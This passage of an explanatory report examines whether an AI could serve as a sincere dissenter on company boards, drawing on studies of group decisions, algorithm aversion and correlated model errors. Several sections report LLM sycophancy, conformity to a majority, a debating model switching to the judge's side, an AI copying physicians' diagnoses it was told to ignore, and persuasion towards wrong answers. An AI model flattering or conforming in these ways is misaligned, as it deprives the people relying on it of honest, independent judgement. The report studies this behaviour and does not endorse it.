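Han and Martelaro (2026) tested something similar with 45 design students in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers*. The students worked alone on a new website where residents could report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some reviewed their work, while others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect.

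For the remaining students, an AI running on GPT-4.1 followed the same steps. It posted four objections, each from the point of view of someone the design might affect, such as a resident or a city employee. The students marked which were useful, and the AI then posted four more.

Students guided by either the AI or written steps reconsidered and improved their designs more than students who only reviewed their work. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a method for finding objections, whoever applies it. But students who used the AI came up with more new ideas, and discarded more, than those who used the written steps.

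This result is more encouraging for programmed dissent than Nemeth's, since the students knew that an AI had generated the objections. But they had no colleagues to agree with, and the study didn't compare the AI with a sincere critic. The students were also still working on a draft, whereas directors who have publicly backed a deal for months may be much less willing to change it.

### What sincerity could mean for an AI

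Philosophers disagree about whether an LLM can believe anything, but a board can define sincere dissent without settling that question. An AI's dissent counts as sincere here if the AI reached its view independently and, when challenged, keeps it unless someone gives it a good reason to change. Programmed dissent doesn't meet this definition because someone else chose the AI's side.

Suppose an AI reads the papers on an acquisition without knowing what the directors think, and advises against it because the target's largest contract is about to expire. The AI should keep its objection if the chair merely repeats that the deal is exciting, but withdraw it if the finance director produces a signed renewal. An AI programmed to object would have to look for another objection after seeing the renewal.

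An AI that can change its position gives directors a reason to engage with it, which Nemeth thinks people lack when they argue with a role-player. Directors can also learn from its responses. If it drops its objection because of the renewal, the contract was probably its main concern, and if it still objects, they can ask what else is wrong.

LLMs don't reliably meet this standard. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured LLMs' opinions on subjective questions, then asked the models to choose a side to defend before a judge whose persona was designed to disagree with those opinions. The models tended to choose the judge's side over the one they had favoured earlier. An AI dissenter that knows what a group's chair wants may also side with the chair.

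The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had originally favoured. Nemeth kept the words the same and changed what people knew about the speaker, but in this study the arguments themselves differed. Listeners may therefore discount assigned dissent, and the LLM may also argue it less persuasively. However, when judges compared arguments side by side, they rated those that went against a model's own view as higher in quality. A board that chose an AI for the quality of its arguments might not get the most persuasive AI.

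Directors might still treat every AI objection as an assigned one, since somebody always has to ask the AI for its opinion. Nemeth's advocate lost her effect even when everyone knew she agreed with her assigned position. But the experimenter had told her which side to take, whereas a board that asks an AI whether a deal is sound leaves the answer open.

The experiments above don't show whether directors would see it that way. The objectors that Chiang, Lee and their colleagues tested all had assigned sides. The AI that ranked essays with pairs of teachers had its own view, but one of the teachers usually agreed with it. A better test would show groups the same AI-written objection, but tell half of them that the AI had been told to object and the other half that it had reached its conclusion independently.

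Even if directors reacted to sincere and programmed dissent in the same way, sincere dissent would give them fewer false alarms. Suppose a board and an AI are each right in 90% of decisions and make their mistakes independently. Over 100 decisions, an AI that objects only when it disagrees would object about 18 times and be right in 9 of them. An AI programmed to object to every decision would object 100 times and be right in 10. The sincere AI would make 9 mistaken objections instead of 90, and would leave only one of the board's 10 errors unchallenged.

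The comparison changes if the board and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If they share 7 of their 10 errors, the independent AI would object only 6 times and catch 3 errors, while the programmed objector would still oppose all 10 bad decisions. Assigned dissent could then be worth its false alarms, because it makes the AI look for problems in plans it would otherwise approve.

A board could use both sincere and programmed dissent. It could ask the AI for a recommendation before telling it what the directors think, then separately ask for the strongest case against their plan. If the two answers are clearly labelled, directors could treat an unfavourable recommendation as some evidence against the plan, and the assigned case as a list of points to check.

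## What decides whether a group ignores the AI or follows it

Whether a group ignores an AI's objection or follows it depends on more than the quality of the objection. People tend to ignore a machine when they have a firm view of their own, and to follow it when they don't or when somebody else agrees with it. Directors who hear an AI object to a deal might barely adjust their view, as people often do when given advice, or they might drop the deal without checking, much as Skitka's students followed a faulty monitoring aid.

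### Trusted more than a stranger, less than oneself

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound too low. They told some participants that this was other people's average guess and told the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. On average, participants moved their guesses 30% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm.

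Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". It appeared even when people predicted songs' chart positions and whether one stranger would be attracted to another. On average, the 119 researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

But people who prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's can still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on guesses from 314 people. An average of that many guesses is usually much better than one person's guess, so participants should have adopted the estimate outright, giving it a weight of 1. They gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from a single person.

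Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. But these people had not yet made an estimate, so they had nothing to defend, unlike directors who have spent months on a deal.

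Participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's experiments, seeing mistakes turned people against the model, but this may not always happen. Logg and colleagues mention earlier research in which people favoured a computer's arguments about logic problems even after seeing it err.

Experts seem to follow advice less than amateurs do. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 U.S. national security professionals. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The amateurs gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs' when the advice came from an algorithm.

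Expertise helps more when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. A board of experienced directors may be more likely to ignore its AI than to defer to it, but the tutors' results suggest that experience protects only partly against wrong advice.

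### The kind of decision

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought the AI was more capable and the decision didn't need to be tailored to a particular person. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task for which people tend to prefer AI.

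On this account, a board might accept an AI's objection to a sales forecast but dismiss its doubts about whether two management teams would get on. The directors would be relying on their beliefs about what AI is good at, which could be wrong in both cases. These averages also have exceptions, such as the people who gave more weight to an algorithm than to humans on romantic attraction.

People may also approve of an AI's advice without acting on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. Directors might therefore praise an AI's objection and still vote as they had planned.

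Asking directors whether they trust AI may not reveal what they will do either. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

Reluctance to use AI may be fading. Across two decades of experiments on consumers, the average aversion was 0.21 standard deviations, but it approached zero in the most recent years (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). Older experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily a board would dismiss an AI today. However, consumers usually choose for themselves, so these experiments can't show what happens when colleagues are watching.

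### When several AIs agree

If a board consulted several AIs, the number that agreed might sway its directors. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person worked alone on 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again.

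Participants made a prediction, read the AIs' predictions and reasons one at a time, and then predicted again. The AIs were simple statistical models called decision trees, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases. In the main study, 260 people saw predictions from one, three or five AIs. The other 88 participants saw predictions from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the AIs.

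Three AIs helped a little more than one on the income and dating tasks. Final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect. The table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it:

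| | Majority right, all three agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all three agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When all three AIs were wrong, people gave up their own correct answers most of the time. A single dissenting AI roughly halved how often they did this, but it also made them much less likely to accept a correct majority, so it lowered both a and b in the earlier formula. People were still poor at telling when the AIs were right.

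Less conformity didn't mean more accuracy. On the income task, when people had disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 57% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 51% if one dissented. The differences on the other two tasks were similar but not statistically significant. Unanimous AIs were right more often than divided ones, so people who resisted them missed some good advice.

This is clearest in the reoffending task with five AIs, where one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% and the share of disputed cases that people got right fell from 67% to 37%. When the AIs split three to two, people finished no more accurate than before seeing any advice, and in the income and reoffending tasks they became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a narrow majority is also weaker evidence than a wide one, so some hesitation was reasonable.

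Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which cases would have a dissenter. The AIs may have agreed on easier cases, so the dissent may not have caused all of these differences. The participants also had no human colleagues, and the dissenting AI disagreed with other AIs. The results suggest that a second AI could help a board that defers too much to its first one. They are weaker evidence on whether an AI can persuade a board that is united against it.

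A board that consults several copies of the same model could feel the pressure of a majority while gaining little extra evidence, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. One participant wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use many AIs to create an "artificial majority".

### When the AI takes somebody's side

Alliances also mattered in the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, where the participants did have human teammates. Nine teams drawn from 23 experienced players played 24 games. On the questions they answered together, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with reasons and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. The AIs used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

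The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. A researcher who watched recordings of the games judged that agreement between the AIs drove 54.8% of the teams' decisions when revising their answers, while the AIs' explanations drove 4.4% and their confidence scores 2.2%.

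Teams did worst when one AI backed their mistake, failing to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. The same team could therefore ignore good advice or follow bad advice, depending on who agreed with whom.

This was an observational study, and an AI may be more likely to share a team's mistake on a hard question, which the team would probably get wrong anyway. Quiz players can often recognise a correct answer when they see it, but directors considering an acquisition usually can't. Still, the pattern fits the experiment with pairs of teachers, in which one teacher doubted herself after the AI agreed with her colleague. An AI that objects alone to a unanimous board will probably be easy to ignore, but if one director agrees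 with it, the others may start to doubt themselves.

Discussing a problem before seeing the AI's advice can also make a group more committed to its own view. In the logic puzzle experiment by Natali and colleagues, every team member first answered privately. Some teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's advice, after which they had another minute to decide. Other teams saw the advice first and then had two minutes to discuss it. The teams that talked first were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice but more likely to reject its correct advice.

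In the teams that talked first, the AI's advice seems to have reduced errors more than discussion did, although Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers still seems to improve performance more than anything else. Combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. The teams made 32 after discussion, and the AI's advice then reduced that number by 41%. However, there were few teams. Those that talked first also had only half as long to consider the advice, so it isn't clear whether they neglected it because they had already committed to an answer or because they ran out of time.

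### Deciding before the AI speaks

A board chair has little control over the directors' experience or their views of AI, but can decide when the AI speaks and what happens after it does. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Reducing aversion isn't enough for a board, because directors also have to reject the AI's bad objections.

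The chair could ask every director to write down a view before hearing from the AI. This would show whether the directors had reached their views independently, and might reveal a doubter who could take up the AI's objection. Gor, Natali and their colleagues collected human answers before showing the AI's, and Córdova and colleagues collected them before their groups began to talk. But every group in these experiments did this, with or without AI, so the results can't show how much it helped.

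The best-known direct evidence comes from individuals. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" methods, such as making people decide for themselves before they saw an AI's recommendation. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced it most, so directors might dislike it if a chair introduced one.

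The form should also let directors answer "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Raising the stakes did not significantly change this. The participants also worked alone, but the finding matters for boards because a director who doesn't know can ask for more information or a later vote. If she writes down that she is unsure before the AI gives a confident answer, it will be harder for her to forget her doubt afterwards.

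It is less clear whether the AI should speak before or after the chair. Once the chair has backed a deal, agreeing with the AI's objection means opposing the chair. If the AI speaks first, directors can respond to its argument without seeming disloyal, but they may also anchor on its answer. None of the group experiments described here varied this order. Lee and colleagues' AI objector usually spoke after the seniors had made their views known, because it needed a majority view to argue against. A reasonable compromise would be for directors to record their views, read the AI's objection, and then hear from the chair.

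The chair must also decide whether the AI should address the whole board or write to each director privately. Córdova and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that they improved decisions equally. Groups shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate when the AI addressed everyone, 1.9 when it wrote to members separately and 1.7 when there was no AI. The difference between 2.3 and 1.9 was not significant, but participants preferred the shared AI on seven of eight ratings. One participant disliked that the private AI "had different responses for every group member".

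### Questions, track records and written replies

An AI could ask what would happen if the target's largest customer left, or it could tell the board to reject the deal. If it asks a question, the directors have no answer to defer to and have to work one out. Córdova and colleagues tested a facilitator that improved decisions even though it couldn't give an informed verdict. Lee and colleagues had their objector ask questions because earlier research suggested that questions prompt more critical thinking than direct counterarguments, but the seniors still usually got their way. Neither experiment compared questions with verdicts.

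The difference may be that Córdova's groups had missing facts to find, while the seniors and juniors in Lee's groups had reasons to want different things. Asking a question can prompt someone to share a fact she has kept to herself, but it can't give people the same priorities.

If the AI gives a verdict, its reasons should point to evidence that directors can check. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But teams also favored explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations were among the screen changes that made individuals more likely to follow the AI but no better at judging when it was right.

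Directors could instead judge the AI by its track record, which should be a better guide than the descriptions of advisers that swayed people in the studies Bailey and colleagues combined. The quiz teams started with no information about their AIs and learned how reliable they were by watching them. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. This is some of the most encouraging evidence from groups, because the teams became better at choosing between AIs, not just more willing to follow them.

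Teams were worse at deciding when to mute an AI. In another part of the game, AIs could answer without permission and lose points for their team, but the team could mute them for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points on average by muting. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came too late, after the AI's mistakes had lost the team points, while 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

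The quiz teams could learn this much because they got many answers quickly. A board would need another way to build a record. It could give the AI the original papers from past deals and compare the AI's advice with what happened, provided the AI hadn't learned the outcomes in training. This would work only for an AI that gives its own view, not for one programmed to object.

Finally, the chair could require a written answer to each objection before the vote. The group experiments described here did not test this, but it would at least stop a board from ignoring an objection without responding. Reading the objection carefully is probably not enough to keep members from following the AI when it is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba made people identify the facts behind each AI's prediction, and most still gave up correct answers when all three AIs were wrong.

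Writing an answer to the objection takes more thought than identifying a fact, but directors could use that thought to defend the deal, as people did when they faced Nemeth's devil's advocate. The chair could make this harder by asking them what evidence would show that the objection was right, and whether anyone had looked for it.

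## Whether the AI will see, and say, what the group has missed

An AI dissenter can help only if it notices problems the directors have missed and keeps raising them when the directors disagree with it, however well the chair times its contribution. It might spot a flaw in a deal but drop the point as soon as the chair objects, or it might argue stubbornly but miss the same flaw as everyone else.

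### Where people and AIs go wrong together

Some of the best evidence that LLMs and people make different mistakes comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When the physician missed it, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

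*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 cases. It correctly diagnosed 13 that most of the senior physicians and most of the less experienced ones got wrong. It missed only four, and most of the physicians missed those too. It would have been an excellent dissenter even though its mistakes overlapped with theirs, because a group needs an AI that is right where the group is wrong and gains nothing from mistakes that only the AI makes.

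Forecasting is closer to what boards do, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared forecasts by people and GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. The 0.96 probably overstates how similarly people and models reasoned, because when an unlikely event happens, any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction.

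Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like the humans' by changing its instructions. Telling it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, while their other instructions made little difference. The contrarian forecasts were more accurate than the ordinary ones on future events but less accurate on the experiments. Combining them with the human forecasts still reduced the humans' error only slightly.

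### Several AIs with similar mistakes

Consulting several AIs may not give a board an independent view, because LLMs often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

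Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of AIs really provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine models, from seven families, had an average correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

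Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent. This may overstate people's independence, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. But *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of telling synthetic legal evidence from real evidence, had a similar result. Four models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while their correlations with human judges were 0.26 to 0.34. A board that already relies on one AI may learn more from another person than from a second AI.

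Choosing models from different makers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap depends on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate model from a different family may be no improvement.

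Many models can also all get the same problem wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

More often, at least one model has the right answer and the others outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions got a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If one of a board's AIs disagrees with the rest, the directors should read its reasons before counting the votes.

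### How an AI loses its independence

An AI that reasons differently from the directors can still reach the same wrong conclusion if it starts from the same slanted material. Suppose management wants to buy a company and writes the only paper on it. The paper calls a fall in sales "a temporary adjustment" and leaves out a lawsuit. The AI can't raise a lawsuit it hasn't read about, and the wording may lead it to take the fall in sales less seriously.

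Two papers suggest that wording does affect LLMs in this way. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), models from four families rated Chinese news events differently depending on how the headline presented them. Adding the body of the article reduced the bias but did not remove it. The headlines also shifted the ratings of 20 human participants in the same direction, so a slanted paper could mislead a board's directors and its AI together. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts when a question was reworded to assume a different answer. "Why is this a good price?" may therefore get a different assessment from "Is this a good price?"

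A board can reduce this problem by giving the AI documents that management did not write, such as the target's filings, court records and customer complaints, and by asking it to list what is missing from management's paper.

An AI trained on a board's past decisions can learn the board's mistakes. If the board has always underestimated the cost of merging two computer systems, its records will show it approving deals that underestimate that cost, and an AI that learns to predict approval will learn to approve them too. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given past board decisions to its AI member. Training the AI on how the deals turned out would be safer.

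An AI that learns from records doesn't always copy the experts it works with. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared models trained on institutional records with a majority vote of experts on 89 pitches for management research. Only the AI was right on 32 pitches, only the experts were right on 13, and both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so shared mistakes expected if their errors were independent. But those experts hadn't produced the records the models learned from. A board that trains an AI on its own decisions has less reason to expect the AI's errors to be independent of its own.

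Directors can also remove the AI's independence by using the same model to prepare for the meeting. If a director asks it whether the target's debts are manageable, and it overlooks a clause that makes them due early, she arrives with the AI's mistake as her own opinion. The model will probably overlook the clause again in the meeting, and its agreement will seem to confirm her view. Using another company's model for the meeting helps only partly, because models share many errors.

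An AI can lose its independence just by reading the group's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. Some physicians consulted the AI from the start, while others pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that, in a later check of 58 cases, the AI repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

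The physicians' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, so the copying may have done little harm in that trial. But the copying does suggest that telling an AI to ignore the directors' view is a poor substitute for withholding it.

### Facts that the group can't confirm

An AI could also improve a decision by knowing something the members don't. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this at universities in Germany with 215 people in 81 teams. Each team chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate Gamma had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. The task was a hidden profile, so most members began with facts that favoured someone other than Gamma.

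Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a GPT-3.5 chatbot called Alex that had every fact. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts. The teams did not know how many of the facts Alex had.

| | Teams | Chose Gamma | Followed the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 25 | 28% | – |
| Three people, AI with all the facts | 28 | 68% | 79% |
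| Two people, AI with some of the facts | 28 | 29% | 41% |

The AI with all the facts could recommend Gamma, and the researchers had told it to compare candidates by their strengths and weaknesses. Its success therefore shows that teams would accept a good answer, but is weaker evidence that an AI can help them find one.

The AI with partial facts was misled in the same way as the humans and recommended one of the weaker candidates. The teams were right to reject its advice, but they still needed its facts. Compared with the teams whose AI had all the facts, they questioned the AI more often, trusted it less (3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47) and discussed its private facts more than twice as much. Yet discussing those facts did not lead to better decisions. Eight of these teams chose Gamma, and in each of them at least one person had preferred Gamma from the start.

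Zercher and colleagues think that members distrusted the private facts because no other person could confirm them. The AI's most valuable information is then also the information people are least likely to believe. The comparison isn't perfect, because the teams with the partly informed AI had only two people, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. But even with a better model, people would still struggle to confirm a fact that only the AI has. A board's AI should therefore state which documents it has read, give a source for each fact, and keep its facts separate from its recommendation, so that directors can reject one and keep the other.

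### Why an AI may agree when it shouldn't

An AI that has found a problem may still not press it. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an LLM's tendency to support what a user says or implies, even when the evidence is against it.

One cause is that companies train LLMs on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second system, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer answers that match their own assumptions, the reward model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake. Further training can then strengthen the LLM's tendency to agree.

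Suppose a user is wrong, and people approve of 60% of answers that agree with the user and 55% of honest corrections. An LLM that only maximizes approval would do best by agreeing every time, even though the difference is small. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), the condition for sycophancy to be rewarded is that agreement wins approval more often than honesty does.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an agreeable AI can mislead even careful people by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. If a chair says the target's customers are loyal, the AI might describe five who have stayed for years. She could reason perfectly from those examples and become more confident without getting closer to the truth, because the AI never looked for customers who had left.

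### Under pressure from a majority

Researchers have adapted Asch's conformity experiments to measure how easily LLMs give way to a group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials. The small model Llama-3.2-3B did so in 40.8%, but none of the others exceeded 16.9%. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

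Both averages are well below the 36.8% that Asch found in people, though the questions were different. Asch's students resisted the wrong majority more when one other participant gave the right answer, but such an ally made no clear difference to the models when the ally and the majority belonged to the same group. On a board, the director who supports the AI's objection and those who reject it would all be human, so her support might not help the AI hold its position as it would help a person.

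The newest models tested can still shift their answers a long way towards a group's. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

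When the model had often produced both words by itself, ten unanimous participants made it choose their word 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average increase of 22 points. But when the group chose a word with a very different meaning, no model's rate of choosing that word changed by more than 2 points.

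This measure differs from Soffer and colleagues' because several words could reasonably fill the blank and the models were not abandoning a correct answer. It may still be the better guide to how an AI would behave on a board. If the directors claimed that a bankrupt company was profitable, the AI would probably keep disagreeing. But there is no obvious answer to whether a good company is worth $140 million or $160 million, so the AI might move towards the directors' figure just when they need a second opinion.

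### An AI that wins when it is wrong

An AI that never gives way can do harm too, if it argues well enough to talk the directors out of a correct decision. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% right. Human persuaders who were paid to succeed lowered accuracy to 62.4% when they argued for wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further, but also raised it more than the humans did when arguing for right answers.

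Persuasiveness therefore increases the effect of both good and bad objections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may well argue better.

Knowing about AI may not protect people much from its mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when an LLM gave them wrong recommendations, even though they had 20 hours of training in using AI. The drop can't be attributed to the LLM's eloquence alone, since people also follow plain prompts from machines, but a director facing a fluent, mistaken objection would be in a similar position.

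### How to test an AI's independence

To find out whether a particular AI is an independent dissenter, a board would have to record the AI's judgement before it learns what the directors think, record the directors' judgements before they see the AI's, and later compare both with what happened. Amoei and colleagues propose this kind of test for hospitals, and illustrate it with 1,000 invented cases:

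| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. The AI could therefore correct the clinician in 8% of cases and mislead the clinician in 6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, roughly half the observed rate. The AI could still be useful, but the hospital should not treat its agreement as a fully independent check.

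A board makes too few large decisions to run this test on them alone. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, if an AI's errors were independent, only 3% of tests with 1,000 cases would confirm that independence, compared with 60% of tests with 20,000. A board could collect results faster by logging forecasts of monthly sales or project completion dates, though an AI whose errors are independent on those forecasts might not make independent errors on mergers.

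The log should also note the model's version and what it had read, because a new version may make different mistakes. After the AI gives its first judgement, someone should show it the directors' view and record whether it changes its judgement and what new evidence it cites. If its first judgements are often better than its final ones, the AI has the knowledge to dissent but abandons its judgements too easily.

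The board can check whether the AI is echoing the directors without waiting to see how the deal turns out. It could give the AI the same papers in many separate sessions, saying in some that the directors favour the deal, in others that they oppose it, and in the rest nothing about their opinion. If the AI's recommendation changes to match the opinion it was given, it is not judging the deal independently.

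## What company boards show about dissent and about AI members

An AI that passed these tests would still have to object in a boardroom, where human directors hardly ever vote against management. When they do, the vote usually changes little, though directors can change a lot in other ways. A few companies have announced AI board members, at least one of which can vote.

### How often directors vote against a plan

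Boards usually keep their minutes private, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) used a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards and their committees heard 1,422 updates and made 1,037 decisions. They rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly, in about 2.5% of decisions, and at least one director voted differently from the others in 3.3%. The rejection rate was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on personnel and benefits.

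Management also gave directors only one option in 99% of decisions. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive picked the replacement himself and told the board afterwards, so the board only had to approve the legal papers. Another board could choose between two sets of assumptions for the company's accounts, but the directors refused and told the people involved to agree on one set. They took a position only after several months, when they had no alternative. An AI dissenter that argued for a rival plan would give such boards a second option, but they may not want one.

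Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting, so they may have had less reason to challenge management than directors elsewhere. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that directors of large listed companies, when interviewed, describe the same reluctance to confront a chief executive.

Since 2004, companies listed in China have had to publish dissenting votes with the directors' names and opinions, so researchers can count dissent across a whole stock market. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected the cases from 2004 to 2012 in which an independent director (one without material business ties to the company) voted against a proposal or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour, so an abstention hurts it as much as a vote against.

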